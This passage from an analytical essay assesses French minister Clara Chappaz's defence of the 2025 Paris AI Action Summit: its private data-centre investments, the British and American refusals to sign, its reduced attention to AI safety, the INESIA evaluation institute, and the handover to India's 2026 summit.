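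Arnaud Le Gall, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, made the more serious objection that announcing €109 billion with only a small role for the state "is not a strategy". The Emirati fund was also a partner in the American Stargate project, and Mistral AI was allied with Microsoft. He asked whether Chappaz had a guarantee that the French and American projects would be kept apart, and whether the centres holding French people's data would really belong to France.

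Chappaz answered that the investments were private projects by international companies, and that France should not "stop at the identity of the funders", because models can't be built without computing capacity. The state was building public capacity for researchers, including the Alice Recoque supercomputer, a €300 million project jointly funded by France and Europe, but she said French companies needed more. On Microsoft, she said Mistral AI needed distributors of that size to sell its models widely.

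She was right that the state could not have replaced this money. Alice Recoque costs less than 0.3% of the private total. Le Gall was unfair if he meant that the government had nothing but the data centres, because she had also set out other parts of the strategy in her opening statement, such as €360 million to help train 100,000 people in AI by 2030.

But she did not answer his question about control, which does depend on who the funders are. Whoever owns a data centre normally decides who can rent its processors and at what price. If capacity runs short, an owner with a stake in Stargate might put its American partners first. France could still use its laws, permits and electricity supply to bargain, and an agreement to reserve part of the capacity for French companies would have addressed much of the objection. Chappaz mentioned no such agreement and did not guarantee that the projects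 would be kept separate.

Chappaz gave a better answer on data. She pointed to SecNumCloud, a French certificate for cloud services that protects sensitive data from foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders, and said that France was pressing for a European equivalent. When Le Gall returned to the subject, complaining that the government did too little to warn companies about American cloud services, Chappaz accepted the criticism and promised to do more. However, the certificate protects only data in certified services and does not determine who owns the new data centres. Le Gall proposed a strategy based on "real economic and social needs", but it did not specify where France would get the computing power.

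### The British and American refusals

Saint-Paul asked Chappaz how she explained the two refusals. The chair thought the United States wanted to keep its lead at any cost and Britain wanted room to catch up. Chappaz did not explain them. She said that talks with Britain were continuing, that it had been heavily involved in the preparations, and that Paris was only a first step, adding, "we wish to rally it to our cause". Her only comment on the United States was that the summit was a diplomatic success even without the two signatures.

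The British government had explained on the day why it did not sign. A spokesperson said that it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought that the text did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street denied following the Americans. In July, Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same two reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

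Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. But if the government really did find the declaration too vague, it needed a more precise text, and Chappaz offered nothing in her reply on governance or national security that might have changed its mind.

Washington gave no reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* noted reports that it disliked the words "sustainable and inclusive AI". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as widespread speculation. It is plausible, since both words are in the declaration's title. Vance's speech makes it likely that the administration also disliked the call for more international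 governance. Chappaz may have been wise not to guess in public at another government's motives, but this meant the deputies learned little about whether the Americans could be persuaded.

### Her answer to Vance

Chappaz responded to Vance's speech because Le Gall had called it part of an "ideological war". She said that France would remain firm and that a company that wants to grow in Europe "must follow European rules". She argued that the Digital Services Act holds platforms responsible for illegal content and does not define which content is good or bad.

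That is a good reply to the charge of censorship on illegal content. But Vance was complaining about opinions that a government considers misinformation, and Chappaz said in the same answer that the law also requires platforms to have means of fighting disinformation. Disinformation is often legal, so somebody has to decide what counts as disinformation. She did not say who would decide, or how the law would protect an unpopular opinion from that judgement.

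On AI itself, Chappaz was closer to Vance than the exchange suggests. She told the committee that she would make sure France applied the EU's AI Act in a way "favourable to innovation", and that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology. Vance had said in Paris that he was glad to find a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the summit's conversations. Chappaz still defended the AI Act as a tool of fair competition, which Vance would probably not have done, but she was firm mainly about Europe's right to set rules for the platforms.

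## Did the summit neglect AI safety, and what was handed on to India?

The Paris summit gave AI safety much less room than the meetings at Bletchley Park and Seoul had. Its critics were mostly concerned about severe risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or that its developers can't control. Chappaz nevertheless told deputies in March 2025 that security had been at the heart of the summit. She had good evidence for this on cybersecurity but little on severe risks. India hosted the next summit in February 2026, and the results Chappaz highlighted from it mainly concerned health research, transparency and the protection of minors.

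### From "safety" to "action"

Bouverot explained the new name in an interview with the Washington AI Network podcast, probably in July 2024. She said that safety tends to focus on the risks, which keeps people from "being on the front foot". *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) reports that, after two earlier summits, she also wanted the name to show the public that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

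Her point about meetings is a good reason to want results, but not to move away from safety. AI companies had made safety promises in Seoul that were due at the Paris summit, and checking whether they had kept them would have been action too. The case for moving away from safety therefore depends on her other reason, that talk of risk holds people back.

Chappaz took a milder view in San Francisco in November 2024, when she objected to leaders who "only talk about safety". That objection leaves room for safety on the agenda, so it is fair to ask how much attention the summit gave it.

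### What the critics said was missing

The Bletchley meeting led to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, coordinated about 100 independent experts, with the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. They published the report in January 2025. On 31 January, Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, still expected it to be presented in Paris (Bello (2025), in *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*).

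Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, says the organisers relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, say the summit "sidelined" the scientists while banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Bengio did speak at many of the side events, according to CSIS, so delegates who wanted to hear about the report could. Leaders who came only for the plenary probably heard very little about it, which is hard to defend because many of their governments had backed it.

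In Seoul, companies had agreed to define the levels of risk they would treat as intolerable unless reduced, and to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. Many did publish, according to CSIS, but the summit programme had no session to follow this up. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes presentations that the participating organisations had hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city.

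The companies deserve some of the blame. CSIS notes that none of them presented its framework at the summit, and that they used the event to show new products. But a promise to publish is much more useful if someone then compares the documents and names the companies that are late or vague, and Paris was the obvious place for governments to do that together.

The critics' third complaint was about the declaration. *Leaked*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, printed a draft dated 30 January and criticised it for barely mentioning risks and having no plan to follow up earlier commitments. In Computer Weekly, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made much the same criticism of the final text and added that it offered no tools for holding companies to account.

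The final text calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", but it sets no steps on severe risks. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) opens instead with the aims of advancing the public interest and bridging digital divides. American pressure may be part of the reason. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported during the summit that the United States had insisted on a statement without any reference to the United Nations, the environmental impact of AI, or existential risk, meaning the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. If the report is right, the drafters gave way on existential risk but kept the environment, and the United States still refused to sign.

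The Future of Life Institute went furthest. According to CSIS, it called on countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that this weakness "led countries not to sign" (Davies 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). That may be true of Britain, which had asked for more on national security, but it is very unlikely to be true of the United States, whose vice president had just told the summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

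The Future of Life Institute wrote in its newsletter the following month, *Meet PERCEY*, that the summit had "ultimately prioritized national investments over meaningful global governance". It also described the American and British refusals to sign as another missed chance to cooperate. The second complaint is odd from an organisation that had asked countries not to sign, unless it had hoped for a stronger text that everyone would accept. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on the risks of AI, democracies' lead in the technology and the coming economic changes.

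The summit is hard to defend as a shift from speculative dangers to present ones, such as bias or threats to privacy, because that shift doesn't seem to have happened. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the declaration did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms", and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of current harms was muted as well. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, did welcome the declaration's move away from the language of "AI safety", though the summit disappointed them in other ways.

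### Chappaz's reply

Chappaz replied to this criticism only in passing. At the hearing of 18 March, Saint-Paul asked her how the government meant to deal with terrorists and criminals who use AI. According to the Assemblée nationale, Chappaz mentioned France's part in international work on the uses of AI and said the summit had made "la question de la sécurité" central, even though it was not called a "Safety summit" like its predecessors.

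The French word "sécurité" can mean security, or protection against attackers, but also safety, which includes preventing harm from the AI system itself. The economy ministry used it in the second sense in July 2024, when it called the planned event a summit on the "sécurité" of AI. Chappaz probably meant both, since she moved from discussing criminals to discussing the AI safety institutes within a few sentences.

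If she meant security, the programme supports her fairly well. On 7 February, during the scientific days, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, presented an analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems, which it had prepared with several other public bodies. ANSSI (2025) also describes an exercise on cyberattacks against AI systems, which the agency organised for the summit at Campus Cyber, a centre for the cybersecurity industry. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* mentions events on 11 February about cybersecurity and information manipulation. The "AI Convergence" challenges, which Chappaz had helped to launch, produced a new ranking of AI systems by security, meant for people choosing one for a high-risk setting. According to the French government, a tool for detecting deepfakes in under three seconds was still unfinished.

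This was useful work, but most of it took place away from the main hall, and trust was only one of the summit's five themes. "At the heart" is therefore an exaggeration even for security. Her claim is much weaker for safety in the Bletchley sense, because the declaration gave governments little guidance on what to do about, for example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### INESIA

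Chappaz's best evidence that safety was not neglected was INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, which she launched on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit opened. According to InDiplomacy, she said it "will help us to understand intelligence models to build trust", so that everyone could use AI with confidence. She had made the same argument in November for the "AI Convergence" challenges, saying that people will adopt AI once they trust it.

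INESIA brings together four existing bodies. ANSSI contributes cybersecurity expertise, and Inria, the national institute for digital science, contributes research. PEReN is a group of government experts who help regulate digital platforms. LNE, the national testing laboratory, had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, according to LNE (2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which is under the prime minister, leads the institute jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate.

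The institute's three tasks are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, work on securing the most advanced ones, and support regulation. Chappaz told deputies that its members could check whether models comply with the AI Act and could also help the private firms that evaluate models for the market.

Christelle D'Intorni asked Chappaz at the hearing what resources INESIA would have, and whether it might end up as "a small observatory" with no weight against the information warfare of the great powers. The comparison was a little unfair, because a different service, Viginum, tracks foreign disinformation for the French government, but the question about resources was a good one. Chappaz replied that the government had taken a "pragmatic" approach, pooling the strengths of existing institutes to avoid the cost of an additional structure. She gave no budget or staff numbers.

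INESIA could start work without years of recruitment because its four members already had laboratories and experienced people, but those experts still have their old jobs. Eight days later, Chappaz told the defence committee that ANSSI had only a third of the staff of its German counterpart, though she thought it made up for this through efficiency. She also said that new European rules would raise the number of organisations subject to cybersecurity obligations from 500 to 15,000, and that cyberattacks had risen by 15% in 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2025). An agency under that much pressure may not have many people to spare for testing AI models, so D'Intorni's worry was more serious than Chappaz's answer suggested.

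INESIA also gave France an institute of its own in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. France had been a member since the launch in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), although LNE wrote that France was joining with the creation of INESIA. French experts contributed cybersecurity datasets to a joint test of models in several languages, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom.

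This part of Chappaz's case is sound. Governments had agreed in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the French government acted on that agreement through INESIA. But INESIA was a national decision announced before the summit, so it is much stronger evidence that France took the testing of models seriously than that the summit did.

France was not alone in moving away from the word "safety". Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In December 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members kept testing advanced models together under the new name. Since the work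 continued despite the change of name, the word "action" in the Paris summit's title matters less than the lack of a session on the companies' frameworks.

### The handover to India

Modi announced in Paris that India would host the next summit. There is little reason to think Chappaz was involved in the decision, since heads of government normally choose the host and Modi was already co-chair. She had told the press in January that India would co-chair the Paris summit, but she was speaking for the government. In her opening statement on 18 March, she called Paris a first step without mentioning India or the next summit.

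Some European officials told CSIS that Paris had produced so few tangible results that they were considering asking for an end to the summit series and for more attention to existing work at the UN and elsewhere. Those who wanted the summits to continue disagreed about how India should handle safety. Tegmark wanted the next summit to "reset the conversation". Campos and Touzet relayed a proposal from Oxford for two tracks, one on the most advanced models and the other on the public benefits of AI.

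Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against bringing Bletchley's aims back into such a broad event. He thought the result would be confused and watered down, and that the United States would more readily accept a narrow process on security risks. He is probably right about the United States, which belonged to the network of safety institutes even though it refused to sign the Paris declaration. But China, which came to Paris, was not in the network. A small technical forum may agree on more, but it can leave out a country whose models matter a great deal.

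Chappaz left the government in October 2025 and became the foreign ministry's ambassador for digital affairs and AI in December. International meetings on AI were much more central to this job than to her ministerial one. Preparations for the New Delhi summit included an Indian-French event at the United Nations on 16 December 2025 and a meeting in Paris on 28 January 2026.

### Her assessment of New Delhi

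In an interview with Fondation France-Asie, shortly before the G7 summit that France was due to host at Évian in June 2026, Chappaz described the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi as a direct follow-up to Paris. She said the question there was "who will write the rules governing AI".

The main result Chappaz claimed for France and India was a commitment by thirteen leading developers of AI models to publish data on how people use their systems and to test their models in languages underrepresented in AI. She saw this as proof that states acting together can influence companies.

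The promises companies made in Paris show that summits can obtain such commitments, as Seoul had already shown. Whether the companies keep them will depend partly on whether a later host asks about them, and the Paris organisers had not asked about the promises made in Seoul. Chappaz mentioned no deadline and no means of checking.

She then named three areas in which New Delhi had moved the debate forward. The first was research, with a new Franco-Indian centre for AI and health at AIIMS, a large public hospital and medical school in Delhi. The second was transparency, where she said major platforms had promised to document their training data. Training data differs from data on how people use a system, and she didn't explain whether this was a separate promise. The third was the protection of minors, where she said France and India shared an approach to regulating the systems that recommend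 content to teenagers.

By this account, India kept much of the French agenda, including wider access to AI and cooperation between countries. Chappaz called India a "natural partner" for Current AI, but her description of the foundation had changed again. Before the Paris summit it was going to develop open-source models in general, and now it was for models suited to underrepresented languages and cultures. That aim is narrower and probably more realistic for a foundation that started with $400 million.

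The clearest change was in what the companies promised. In Seoul they had agreed to decide which risks were intolerable, while in New Delhi, as Chappaz describes it, they agreed to report on AI use and to test their models in more languages. The new promises may help with safety, since a model that behaves well in English could behave worse in a language its developer rarely tests, but they don't commit a company to hold back a dangerous model. Chappaz was choosing the results that mattered most to France, so people in New Delhi may have discussed severe risks even though she doesn't mention them.

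Much of her work as ambassador was commercial. She accompanied Macron to Japan and South Korea in spring 2026, and cited the agreements signed there as examples of what French digital diplomacy could achieve. Mistral AI was to deploy its models in Japan with the technology company NTT Data, and Current AI partnered with the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The third way of 2024 had been French and European, but she now spoke of building a "third path" with Asian partners.

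She named industrial ties with Asia and the protection of democracy as the two priorities for this diplomacy in the years ahead. By protecting democracy, she meant protecting minors and fighting disinformation. She came closest to the concerns raised at the Bletchley summit when she talked about China, which she called both a partner and a competitor. She said France was discussing the security of AI systems and the governance of models with Beijing, and that such problems "require all major powers to be at the table".
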